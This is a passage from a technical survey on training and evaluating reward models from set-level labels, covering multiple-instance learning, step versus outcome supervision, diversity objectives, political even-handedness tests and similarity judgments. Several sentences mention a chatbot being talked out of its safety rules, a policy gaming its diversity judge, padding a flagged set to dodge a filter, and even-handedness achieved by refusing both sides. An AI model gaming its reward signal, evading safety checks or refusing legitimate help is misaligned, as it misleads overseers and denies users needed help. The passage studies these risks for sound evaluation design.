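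Engineers can avoid much of this ambiguity by mixing items differently across sets. They can't when the sets are fixed in advance, as with the steps of a solution or the replies in a conversation. A model may still separate such items by generalising from similar ones, but how it separates them then depends on the model as well as the labels.

### What a flag rate implies about the fault rate

Suppose 1 percent of responses are faulty, independently of one another, and annotators judge sets of ten. A set escapes a flag only if all ten responses are acceptable, so the share of flagged sets is

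1 − (1 − 0.01)^10 = 9.6 percent.

An engineer who observes this flag rate can't conclude that 1 percent of responses are faulty unless faults are independent. Each flagged set could contain anything from one faulty response to ten. With one each, the fault rate is 0.96 percent. With ten each, it is 9.6 percent, which might happen if a few users talk the chatbot out of its safety rules and every later reply is unsafe. For sets of size n with a flag rate of F, the data imply only that

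F / n ≤ fault rate ≤ F,

however many sets annotators label.

Building the sets at random solves this problem. If each set consists of ten responses drawn at random from a large pool, the faults are independent whatever caused them, and a flag rate of 9.6 percent implies a fault rate of 1 percent. If the sets already exist, as with conversations of equal length, annotators can instead judge one randomly chosen reply from each. With about 1,000 of these labels, they could estimate a fault rate of 1 percent to within roughly 0.6 percentage points, precise enough to rule out 9.6 percent.

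### How large the sets should be

A yes-or-no label carries the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. For independent faults at rate p, annotators flag half of all sets when (1 − p)^n = ½, which gives

n = log 2 / −log(1 − p), or about 0.69 / p.

The best size by this measure is 69 items for a fault rate of 1 percent, and 13 or 14 for a rate of 5 percent.

| Fault rate | Set size | Sets flagged | Chance that an item in a flagged set is faulty | Information per label |
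|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% | 10.5% | 0.46 bits |
| 1% | 69 | 50% | 2.0% | 1.00 bits |
| 5% | 14 | 51% | 9.8% | 1.00 bits |
| 5% | 50 | 92% | 5.4% | 0.39 bits |

In the last row, a flag raises the chance that a given item is faulty from 5 percent to only 5.4 percent. An unflagged set is much more useful because it clears fifty items at once, but only 8 percent of sets are unflagged. Sets this large are mainly useful for estimating the fault rate. If the items are drawn at random, a fixed number of labels gives the most precise estimate when about 80 percent of sets get a flag.

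These sizes get the most information from each label, but not from an annotator's time. At a fault rate of 1 percent, judging responses one at a time gives 0.08 bits per response read, compared with 0.05 for sets of ten and 0.01 for sets of 69. People reading 69 responses will also miss some faults, and each miss can wrongly clear an item. Large sets are therefore worthwhile when the work of labelling depends on the number of labels rather than the number of items, as when a program checks the final answer to a long calculation.

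### Training and checking a model of single items

Sabato and Tishby prove that the number of labelled sets needed for learning to predict flags grows only logarithmically with set size. But this result is about predicting flags for new sets, which a model can do well without identifying the items that caused the flags.

A simple way to train a model of single items is to give each item the label of its set. The labels from unflagged sets are correct, but most labels from flagged sets are wrong. If 5 percent of items are faulty and each set has 14 items, 90 percent of the items in flagged sets are acceptable. Sabato and Tishby cite a theorem by Blum and Kalai which shows that, if items are independent, any method that can learn efficiently despite this one-sided noise can also learn from flagged sets.

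Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, show how to estimate a model's error rate on single items without any item labels. The method needs independent items and a known share of acceptable ones:

1. Count every item the model calls acceptable as a mistake, as if all items were faulty.
2. Use the items in unflagged sets as a sample of acceptable items. Subtract the share the model calls faulty from the share it calls acceptable.
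3. Multiply this difference by the overall share of acceptable items, and subtract the result from the first figure.

Suppose a model classifies 92 percent of all items as acceptable, and 96 percent of those in unflagged sets. If 95 percent of items really are acceptable, its error rate is 92 − 0.95 × (96 − 4), or 4.6 percent. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed share, and falls to 2.8 percent if the engineer believes that 97 percent are acceptable.

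Peng and Zhang also use this estimate as a training loss. They found that a flexible network could push it far below zero if the loss for a single item had no upper limit, so they used squared error on predicted probabilities, which is never more than 1.

### Learning step rewards from whole trajectories

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) applies the sum rule to trajectories. Each trajectory is a set of steps, and its label is its return. The model assigns a reward to each step, and training reduces the squared difference between the sum of these rewards and the label.

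They also allow the reward for a step to depend on earlier steps, since someone who watches a whole clip remembers how it began. In a task called Key, an agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key. The agent's recorded position is the same with or without the key, so a reward based on position alone can't fit the labels. The researchers therefore used a neural network with a memory that it updates at every step. The table shows the mean squared errors for this task.

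| Model | Error in returns | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, scores the whole trajectory | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, scores each step | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Memory, scores each step with direct access to its features | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The model that scored whole trajectories predicted returns best. The researchers calculated its step rewards afterwards, taking each step's reward as the change in the model's score when that step was added to the trajectory. These rewards varied widely between runs and were hardly better on average than those of the model with no memory. A low error on set labels is therefore poor evidence that a model's item scores are right.

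Across five tasks, agents trained with the last model in the table came closest to the performance of agents trained on the true rewards and hidden information, and on two tasks they did better. But programs supplied all the labels, and the researchers knew in advance how much memory each task needed. They partly tested the effect of human error by swapping labels between trajectories. In nearly all cases, they had to swap at least 30 percent of the labels before the last model became as inaccurate as the memoryless one was with clean labels.

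Even perfect labels can't separate the rewards of steps that always occur together. If every delivery includes one pick-up and one drop-off, rewards of 3 for the pick-up and 2 for the drop-off give the same returns as 0 and 5.

### Finding the wrong step from the final answer

Checking the final answer to a mathematical problem is easy, but paying people to check every step is expensive. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a model to locate errors using only final answers. They treat a solution as a set whose items are its prefixes (step 1, steps 1 and 2, and so on). A prefix is faulty if it contains an error, so every longer prefix is faulty too. The shortest faulty prefix ends at the first error.

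The model gives each prefix t a probability p(t) of being faulty. To train it on final answers, the researchers need a pooling function, which combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution. They use a weighted average:

pooled prediction = sum over prefixes of w(t) × p(t), where w(t) = exp(p(t)/α) / [sum over all prefixes j of exp(p(j)/α)].

The temperature α controls how much weight goes to the prefixes that look most faulty. The result approaches the largest probability (max-pooling) as α approaches zero, and the plain average as α grows. Peng and Zhang describe an equivalent 2005 formula by Ray and Craven, so the pooling function is not new.

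In one of the paper's examples, a solution about distinct integers uses the number 2 twice in its third step. The model gives the solution's four prefixes probabilities of 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94. The pooled prediction is 0.65 if α is 1 and 0.89 if α is 0.2. Max-pooling would give 0.94, and averaging would give 0.50.

Max-pooling follows the any-item rule exactly, but it failed here. In an early experiment, the model's predictions for incorrect solutions stayed near zero until the last step, then rose sharply. Its accuracy at locating errors improved at first and then collapsed. This happened because the last prefix is the whole solution, so a model can predict the label from it without using the earlier ones. The table shows the pooled prediction for a ten-step solution whose first error is in step 5, when a model is certain about every prefix.

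| Prefixes the model calls faulty | Max-pooling | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 (correct) | 1 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 only | 1 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| All ten | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The target is 1 because the final answer is wrong. Max-pooling can't distinguish the three models, while the other functions give a better score to the correct model than to the one that looks only at the last step. But they also give a slightly or much better score to the model that calls everything faulty. Only correct solutions discourage this, because calling any of their prefixes faulty increases the loss.

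The paper's main theorem shows when this pressure is enough. With unlimited data, the true prefix labels uniquely minimise the expected loss if three conditions hold:

- The set's label follows the any-item rule.
- The number of items in a set has an upper limit, and α is small enough.
- Acceptable items appear in unflagged sets often enough. For any group of them, sets that contain one are at most M times as likely to be flagged as unflagged, for some fixed number M.

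The last condition rules out an acceptable item that always appears beside a faulty one. This condition fails if the system generating the solutions starts a hard problem correctly but never finishes it correctly, because its correct first steps then appear only in flagged sets. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the minimum.

The experiments don't fully match the theorem. The researchers set α to 1 in their main tests because it worked best on one part of ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which people have marked the first error. At that value, a ten-step solution that goes wrong only at the end gets a pooled prediction of 0.23 even if the model labels every prefix correctly. The model can reduce its loss on that solution by labelling correct steps as faulty, so α is probably too large for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

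The method still beat others that don't use human step labels on ProcessBench, whose scores combine accuracy at locating errors with accuracy at recognising correct solutions. Its average score was 37.6 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 30.9 and 38.1 for the best alternatives. Without the part of the benchmark used to choose α, the larger model's lead shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0. On the hardest part, that model located only 11 percent of errors.

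Final answers are also imperfect labels, since a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. To avoid this problem, the researchers took solutions with human step labels and kept only whether each solution contained an error. A third model trained on these labels scored 64.3, close to the score of the same model trained on the step labels. When they replaced 20 percent of the correct solutions with faulty ones labelled correct, the score fell only to 62.0. In a test covering 14 subjects, the method scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for training on step labels.

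### Whether step labels are worth the cost

Labelling only the outcome of a trajectory is called outcome supervision, and labelling each step is called process supervision. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an influential early comparison, trained reward models on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, then used each model to pick the best of 500 new solutions. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. But the comparison used equal numbers of labelled solutions, and step labels cost more per solution when people provide them.

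Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome labels are not fundamentally much harder to learn from. They fit step rewards to returns, as Early and colleagues do, and prove that the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most about

H^1.5 × √(C × log(K/δ) / N).

H is the number of steps, N is the number of labelled trajectories, K is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did.

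The result is surprising because a fitted model's errors can cancel within a trajectory. The model might overrate one step by 3 and underrate the next by 3, and a new policy might take only the first. The proof relies on different paths passing through the same states. If the data contain many paths into and out of a state, errors can cancel on all of them only if the total error before that state is nearly the same on every path. Errors of this kind amount to potential shaping, which doesn't change the best policy. The theorem therefore supports using outcome labels to train a policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the score of any single step is right.

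There are three other reasons not to read the result as showing that the two kinds of label are equally good:

- The label must be the sum of the step rewards, and the true reward must be among the candidates. A final answer that is wrong because of one bad step follows the any-item rule instead.
- The bound allows outcome labels to need more data by a factor that grows as a power of H. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many trajectories for the same bound.
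- Paths never merge if the state is the whole text so far, as it usually is for a language model. If a new policy doubles the probability of each of 20 steps on some path, C is at least 2^20, or about a million. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that their measure of coverage offers little advantage in this setting.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that step labels need about n / log n times fewer examples for chains of n steps, which is 6.7 times fewer for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100. The paper recommends step labels only when an engineer can verify that the steps are not redundant. Its result is compatible with the earlier theorem, which allows a gap of this size.

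The gap can be far larger when a system must explore to collect its own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a two-step problem whose reward depends on d features. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards, but exponentially in d with outcomes alone. They also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under other conditions, so the structure of the problem matters more than the number of steps.

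Engineers can also turn outcomes into step scores by having a system finish a solution many times from each step. If 60 percent of attempts starting just before a step succeed, and 20 percent of those starting just after it do, the step's advantage is −40 percentage points. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that maximising the true advantage leads to the best policy, whereas using the success rate after each step as the reward can lead to a worse one. But an advantage measures how a step changes the system's chance of success, not whether the step is correct, so a valid step toward a method the system can't complete would get a low score.

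### Testing whether a model follows the any-item rule

A model can predict flags correctly by learning what is missing from flagged sets. If every harmless conversation in the training data includes a greeting, the model might flag any conversation without one. Under the any-item rule, however, a missing harmless item is never a reason for a flag.

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, designed a test for this mistake. In the training data, flagged sets contain faulty items, while unflagged sets contain a harmless marker that is very easy to detect. In the test data, the marker is in the flagged sets instead. A model that detects faulty items is unaffected, but one that relies on the marker's absence reverses the labels.

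The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random flagged set a higher score than a random unflagged one. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in the test. Four of the five popular neural network designs scored 1.0 in training and 0.0 in the test. The fifth barely learned the training task. One of the four uses attention, where the network learns how much weight to give each item. *PPGuide* (2026) also uses an attention-based model, to mark which parts of a robot's trajectory led to success or failure, so a similar test would be useful there.

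Two neural networks passed with an AUC of 1.0. One is an older design that scores every item separately and takes the maximum. The other is CausalMIL, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduce in *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. CausalMIL is designed to separate the features that make an item faulty from those that only come with its set.

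An engineer can run the same test on a reward model that learns from set labels:

1. Collect responses that people have individually labelled safe or unsafe. Build unflagged sets from safe responses only, and include at least one unsafe response in each flagged set.
2. Choose a harmless response that is easy to recognise, such as a weather forecast. Add one to every unflagged training set and to none of the flagged ones.
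3. Train a separate copy of the reward model on these sets, using the intended pooling function and loss.
4. Build test sets from new responses, with a forecast in every flagged set and none in the unflagged ones.
5. Calculate the AUC on both groups of sets, reversing the sign of the scores if a high reward means a safe set. Apply Raff and Holt's criterion for failure.
6. Score the individual responses as well. Unsafe ones should score worse than both the safe ones and the forecasts.

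Step 6 matters because a model can pass the test without following the rule. Raff and Holt found that an older method passed even though its designers had deliberately ignored the any-item rule. For a model that scores reasoning steps, the marker can be a harmless extra step in correct solutions. Taking the maximum over prefixes doesn't ensure that such a model follows the rule, because the model reads all the earlier text when it scores a prefix and can detect that the marker is missing.

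In another of Raff and Holt's tests, a set should be flagged only if it contains both of two kinds of item. The training sets contain one or two copies of each kind present, but the unflagged test sets contain 35 to 40 copies of a single kind. One network's AUC fell from 0.995 to zero, which suggests that it had learned to count items instead of checking for both kinds.

A quicker check, for a model that has already been trained, is to add safe responses to a flagged set. This should never make the set look safer. Suppose a set has one unsafe response and three safe ones, and the model scores each of them perfectly. Adding six more safe responses lowers the set's fault score from 0.25 to 0.10 under average pooling. Under the weighted average, the score falls from 0.48 to 0.23 if α is 1, but only from 0.98 to 0.94 if α is 0.2. With a fixed cut-off and a large α, a user could keep a set with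 an unsafe response from being flagged by adding safe ones.

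## Judging properties that only a set has

Under the any-item rule, every flag is caused by at least one individual response, even if the flag doesn't identify which. Other properties belong only to the set. Four good answers may all give the same advice. A chatbot may tell one user that bleach is safe on tile grout and tell another that it isn't, and both answers may look reasonable. It may also write a long case for one political party and a short one for its opponent, though either essay would be acceptable alone. To learn about variety, coverage, consistency or equal treatment, an engineer has to ask about sets.

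### Why item comparisons can't reveal a taste for variety

Suppose a chatbot gives each user two responses. Response A has a reward of 1.0, its near-duplicate A′ has 0.9, and B, which takes a different approach, has 0.6. A set's reward is the sum of its items' rewards, minus a penalty λ if it contains both A and A′.

| Set | Reward | If λ = 0 | If λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, A′} | 1.9 − λ | 1.9 | 1.4 |
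| {A, B} | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| {A′, B} | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The penalty never affects a comparison between single responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A beats B 60 percent of the time whether λ is 0 or 100. These comparisons therefore can't identify λ, however many are collected, so they can't show whether {A, A′} or {A, B} is the better set to offer.

A single comparison of sets narrows down λ. If someone who makes no mistakes prefers {A, B} to {A, A′}, then 1.6 is more than 1.9 − λ, so λ exceeds 0.3. Noisy answers can reveal the size of λ. If choices between sets follow the Bradley–Terry model and {A, B} wins 60 percent of the time, λ is 0.3 + log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.7.

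Both calculations use the reward gap of 0.3 between A′ and B, which comes from item comparisons. Without it, a preference for {A, B} could just mean that B is better than A′. But using it in the second calculation assumes that people's judgments of sets are exactly as noisy as their judgments of items, which is doubtful because sets take longer to read. An engineer can avoid this assumption by adding a response C that is unlike the others and asking people to compare {A′, C} with {B, C}. The reward of C cancels out, so this comparison measures the gap from judgments of sets.

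### Structure makes a set reward learnable

If every set can have any reward, m responses require 2^m − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty set. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Maly, 2021) gives this exponential growth as the reason people can't state their full preferences over sets. The engineer also can't use comparisons of some sets to infer anything about the rest without assuming a connection between them.

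| Assumption about the set reward | Unknowns for 20 responses |
|---|---|
| Any set can have any reward | 1,048,575 |
| The same, but only for sets of four | 4,845 |
| Item rewards, plus a separate adjustment for each pair | 210 |
| Item rewards, minus λ times the known similarity of each pair | 21 |
| Sum of item rewards | 20 |

With the third option, the data can't separate item rewards from adjustments if people only judge sets of one size. For sets of two, an engineer could set every item's reward to zero, add 1.6 to the adjustment for {A, B}, and make the corresponding change for every other pair, without changing any prediction. Including sets of different sizes solves this, and single responses count as sets of one.

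The fourth option needs a measure of similarity, which can itself come from people's judgments, and a rule for combining similarities. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, negate the average similarity across all pairs in the set. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, sort responses into groups and divide the number of groups in the set by the number of responses. Suppose one set has two answers of each of two kinds, while another has three of one kind and one of the other. The second rule scores them equally, since both contain two kinds. The first rule scores the evenly split set as more varied, because only two of its six pairs match, compared with three in the other set. Asking people to compare such sets is an easy way to choose between the rules.

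### What people imagine will happen to the set

Economists have long studied how preferences over objects relate to preferences over sets. In a survey, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) ask how someone who prefers x to y should rank {x}, {y} and {x, y}. They find a sensible reason for each of six rankings.

| Ranking, best first | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| {x}, then {x, y}, then {y} | Chance picks one item from the set |
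| {x}, then {x, y} and {y} tied | Chance picks, and the person assumes the worst |
| {x} and {x, y} tied, then {y} | The person picks, and cares only about the result |
| {x, y}, then {x}, then {y} | The person gets both items, and both are good |
| {x}, then {y}, then {x, y} | The person gets both items, and both are bad |
| {x, y}, then {x} and {y} tied | The person values only having a choice |

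The form should therefore specify how the system will use the set. A chatbot that sends one of its drafts at random fits the first row. A menu of suggested replies fits the third, and a list that the user will read from start to finish may fit the fourth or fifth. If annotators imagine different uses, they will be answering different questions, and they will seem to disagree about the responses even when they don't.

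### Plausible rules for ranking sets conflict

An engineer might hope to avoid set judgments by deriving them from item rankings. Two rules seem hard to reject if chance will pick one item from the set:

- **Dominance:** adding an item that is better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one that is worse than everything makes it worse.
- **Independence:** if one set is better than another, adding the same new item to both doesn't reverse their order.

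Kannai and Peleg proved in 1984 that if someone ranks at least six items without ties, no ranking of all the non-empty sets of those items satisfies both rules. Geist and Endriss (2014) give a short proof in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*. We number the items from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

1. Under both rules, a set must be exactly as good as the pair made up of its best and worst items. For example, {2, 3} is better than {3} by dominance, so adding 1 to both shows that {1, 2, 3} is at least as good as {1, 3}. Similarly, {1, 2} is worse than {1}, so adding 3 shows that {1, 2, 3} is no better than {1, 3}.
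2. Suppose {3} is better than {2, 5}. Adding 6 to both makes {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. By step 1, {3, 4, 5, 6} is then at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. This contradicts dominance, because 2 is better than everything in the first of these sets.
3. So {2, 5} must be at least as good as {3}, which is better than {4} by dominance. Adding 1 makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}. By step 1, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is then at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. This also contradicts dominance, because 5 is worse than everything in the second set.

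A stricter version of independence requires the better set to stay strictly better. Three items are then enough for a contradiction, because step 1 would make {1, 2, 3} both better and worse than {1, 3}.

A numerical reward for sets also ranks them, so it must break at least one of the rules. A sum of positive item rewards breaks dominance, because adding a poor response still raises the total. An average breaks independence, because a new item changes the average of a small set more than that of a large one. The reward with the penalty λ also breaks independence. It ranks A′ above B, but adding A to both reverses their order if λ is more than 0.3. This reversal follows from a preference for variety, so it isn't a defect.

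Maly explains that the conflict can disappear if only some sets need to be ranked. For instance, neither rule applies when all the sets have the same size, but then the rules don't help derive set rewards either. Intuition is also unreliable for judging which rules are compatible. Geist and Endriss used a computer to search about a million combinations of 20 published rules and found 84 impossibility theorems, including one about a combination that an earlier paper had declared consistent.

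### Training on a set's reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a policy no reason to vary its responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that if several responses tie for the highest reward, always giving the same one is an optimal policy. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages this, but engineers keep it weak enough for the policy to improve. In a summarisation experiment in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025), RLHF reduced the share of distinct word sequences in one model's outputs from 0.40 to 0.21.

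Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, propose set reinforcement learning as a remedy. The policy produces n trajectories independently, and training maximises the average value of

f(trajectory 1, …, trajectory n),

where f scores the trajectories together. This is not always a new problem. If f is the average of the individual rewards, maximising it is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. In general, the problem reduces to the ordinary one if some fixed reward for single trajectories has the same average as f under every policy. A penalty for near-duplicates doesn't reduce in this way, because the value of writing A depends on how often the policy also writes A′.

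A polychromic objective multiplies a set's average reward by its diversity, so a set scores well only if it has both. The next problem is how to divide the credit. In the original method, every trajectory in a set gets the same credit, which is the set's score minus the average score of other sets. Poly-EPO adapts this to language models:

1. Generate N responses to a prompt and check whether each is correct.
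2. Have a language model group the responses by their reasoning strategy.
3. Form sets of n responses from the N, and score each set by its average reward times its number of strategies divided by n.
4. Give each response the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets.

Orney and colleagues prove that, on average, this gives the correct update for the set objective, apart from a constant factor.

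Suppose a model writes four solutions to a problem, and three of them are correct and use the same method. The table shows how much credit each response gets when the sets have three members.

| Fourth solution | Credit for the fourth | Credit for each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, new method | +0.083 | −0.028 |
| Wrong, new method | +0.028 | −0.009 |
| Correct, same method | 0 | 0 |
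| Wrong, same method | −0.028 | +0.009 |

In the second row, training makes the wrong solution more likely and the correct ones less likely. Orney and colleagues want this, because a promising method may fail the first few times a model tries it. But a meaningless solution would earn the same credit if the judge mistook it for a new method. This can't happen if a set's reward is 1 when at least one response is correct and 0 otherwise, because a wrong response then never gets positive credit.

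### Results of set reinforcement learning

Hamid and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents that follow instructions in a grid of rooms. They measured a set's diversity as the fraction of its trajectories that visited different rooms. The table compares the method's success rates with the best result from two standard algorithms, each with and without a bonus for trying rare actions. In the last two columns, the agents started in rooms where they had not started during training.

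| Task | Best standard method | Polychromic | Best standard, new start | Polychromic, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 73.4% | 80.2% | 41.3% | 60.6% |
| Pick up an object | 56.0% | 63.2% | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Sequence of instructions | 47.8% | 47.0% | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Hardest mixed tasks | 38.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% | 34.3% |
| Four rooms | 92.6% | 92.4% | 82.7% | 88.7% |

The gains are more consistent from new starting points, perhaps because variety in training gives an agent more than one route to use. However, visiting different rooms is obviously useful in this environment, and a program can count them without error. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn from a good measure of variety, but it doesn't show how to get such a measure.

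Poly-EPO addresses a more realistic version of that problem. Orney and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems and used another small model to judge strategies. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO, a standard algorithm, and with GRPO plus a diversity bonus for each response, based on the same judge's groups. Poly-EPO increased the share of test problems solved at least once in k attempts by up to 20 percent. By 32 attempts, the untrained model was beginning to overtake both versions of GRPO. During training, the number of correct strategies per problem fell under GRPO, stayed about level with the bonus and rose under Poly-EPO.

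The comparison with the bonus is the most informative, because it suggests that scoring whole sets helped beyond measuring diversity. The count of strategies is weaker evidence than the test results, because the judge that produced it also supplied the training signal. The model could have learned to write solutions that look different to that judge but aren't. Orney and colleagues list this kind of gaming as a risk.

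Engineers can also put a set property into ordinary pairwise data. Lanchantin and colleagues generate a pool of responses to each prompt, then pair the most unusual of the high-scoring responses with the most typical of the low-scoring ones. Training on these pairs made invented characters' names, birthplaces and jobs up to 45.6 percent more varied than standard training did, with similar quality. But the winner of each pair depends on the rest of the pool. Every valid character in this task had the same reward, which means many of the pairs recorded only which character was rarer. A reward model later trained on these pairs would learn to score uncommon names higher. Such a dataset should therefore include the whole pool and the rule for choosing pairs.

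### How reliably people and models rate variety

Tevet and Berant tested whether people can recognise variety. They had crowd workers write sets of five responses that differed in content, and other sets of five that repeated the same content in different words. Ten other workers then rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of sets that each measure classified correctly at its best cut-off. Guessing would give 50 percent.

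| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average rating | 95% | 81% | 89% |
| Best neural similarity model | 90% | 79% | 82% |
| Share of distinct word sequences | 77% | 67% | 68% |

The researchers chose each cut-off on the same sets they used to test it, so these figures are slightly too high. The neural models date from 2020 or earlier, and current ones may well match people. Counting distinct word sequences remains a poor measure of content, because rewording raises the count.

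Tevet and Berant's results also suggest how to ask the question. Rating a whole set worked better than rating every pair in it and averaging, although the pairs cost three times as much. In a test where a model's randomness setting controlled the variety, whole-set ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with that setting, and averaged pair ratings had 0.74. Sets of more than ten responses were too hard to judge. Even when asked only about differences in form, people gave higher ratings to sets with more varied content. Asking which of two sets was more diverse had no clear advantage over asking for a rating.

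Model judges seem good enough for comparing systems, but less so for labelling individual sets. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), people and a model judge scored which of two systems gave the more diverse set of four responses to each prompt. The average scores were nearly the same (0.66 from people and 0.67 from the judge, where 0.5 is a tie), so the judge was right about which system was more diverse. The paper calls the human and judge scores highly correlated, but the correlation across the 18 prompts it lists is only about 0.41, so the judge's scores were not very informative about which prompts showed the difference.

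High overall agreement can hide the same weakness. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that two people agreed on 91.6 percent of labels, and a model judge agreed with people on 89.9 percent. These figures combine questions about quality with questions about genre, tone and style, on which people agreed substantially less. On those latter questions, the judge matched the combined human answer slightly more often than people matched each other. The paper explains that this doesn't mean the judge is better than a person, because combining answers averages out individual quirks.

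### Testing for equal treatment

Equal treatment is a property of responses to different prompts, so comparing responses to the same prompt can't reveal it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of prompts. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an argument for the Republican approach to healthcare and one for the Democratic approach. A model judge reads both responses and decides whether they have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mainly from American politics.

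| Model (late 2025) | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic developed two of these models and used one, Sonnet 4.5, as the judge. To check the judge for bias, the company repeated part of the grading with other models. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94 percent, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. High agreement is partly expected by chance, because most pairs pass. Two judges who each passed a random 90 percent of pairs would agree 82 percent of the time.

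The disagreements also followed a pattern. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response was polite but avoided the request, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive answer. Judges told to assess "even-handedness" can evidently apply different standards, so the form should say which differences count.

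A model could treat both sides equally by refusing to help either. Anthropic's criterion rules this out by requiring both responses to be helpful, and the test also reports refusals separately. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4. The even-handedness score doesn't show which party a model favours, so a model that always gives one party the better essay could get the same score as a model that favours each party half the time. Recording which response was stronger would distinguish them.

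### What a set judgment hides

When a set fails because of a relationship between its items, there may be no fact about which item caused the failure. Removing either A or A′ ends the repetition. If λ is 0.5, {A, A′} has a reward of 1.4. Removing A lowers this by 0.5 and removing A′ lowers it by 0.4, so the two contributions add up to only 0.9. Any method that divides the full 1.4 between them relies on a convention, and another convention would give different item scores.

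When two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. The label "inconsistent" doesn't show which, and a policy that learns only from this label could avoid it by making the same mistake every time. Someone also has to check the answers against the facts.

Variety can also make up for poor quality in a set's score. Under the polychromic objective, four correct solutions that use two methods score 1 × 2/4, or 0.5. Two correct and two wrong solutions that use four methods score 0.5 × 4/4, which is also 0.5. Human raters tend to make the opposite mistake. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant found that people gave varied sets low diversity ratings if the responses were bad. They therefore told workers to rate the quality of one response first, then to ignore quality when rating diversity.

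The safest approach is to collect a quality label for each response as well as a judgment of the set. If every response is acceptable but the set fails, an engineer can replace one response at a time and ask people to judge the new sets. For a lopsided pair of political essays, the engineer might keep the longer essay and replace the shorter one with a fuller version. If the new pair passes, the short essay is enough to explain the failure, although shortening the long one might have worked just as well.

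## Grouping behaviours by similarity

A reward that penalises repetition needs a measure of which responses repeat each other. Engineers can get one by asking people which behaviours are alike, without asking which are good. This method groups behaviours, whereas mixture models group annotators by their tastes.

### Three ways to ask

The simplest method is to show people two responses and ask whether they are the same or different. People have different thresholds for calling two responses the same. Answers B and D about bathroom mould give the same advice in different words, so one person will call them the same and another won't. People also have no context for the comparison when they see only two items, as *Optimizing Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2016) points out. Asking for a similarity score doesn't help much, because raters use the scale differently. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives this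 as the reason researchers turned to triplets.

In a triplet question, the respondent sees three items and picks the two that are most alike. This is the same as picking the odd one out, the form used in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024). If the respondent picks B and D from A, B and D, then B is closer to D than to A, and D is closer to B than to A. Some studies instead fix one item as an anchor and ask which of the other two is closer to it, which gives only one of these comparisons.

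In free sorting, people see a page of items and sort them into as many groups as they like. Workers in *Clustering Without Knowing How To* (2022) did this by marking similar pictures of clothes with the same colour. Sorting 20 responses gives a same-or-different judgment for each of the 190 pairs, and the sorter can see how much the responses vary. But all 190 judgments come from one person, who probably used one rule throughout.

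### What the answers determine

If people answer same-or-different questions consistently, their answers partition the responses into groups, with each response in exactly one group. The answers can become inconsistent when a response is reworded in small steps, because someone may call each version the same as the one before but call the first and last versions different.

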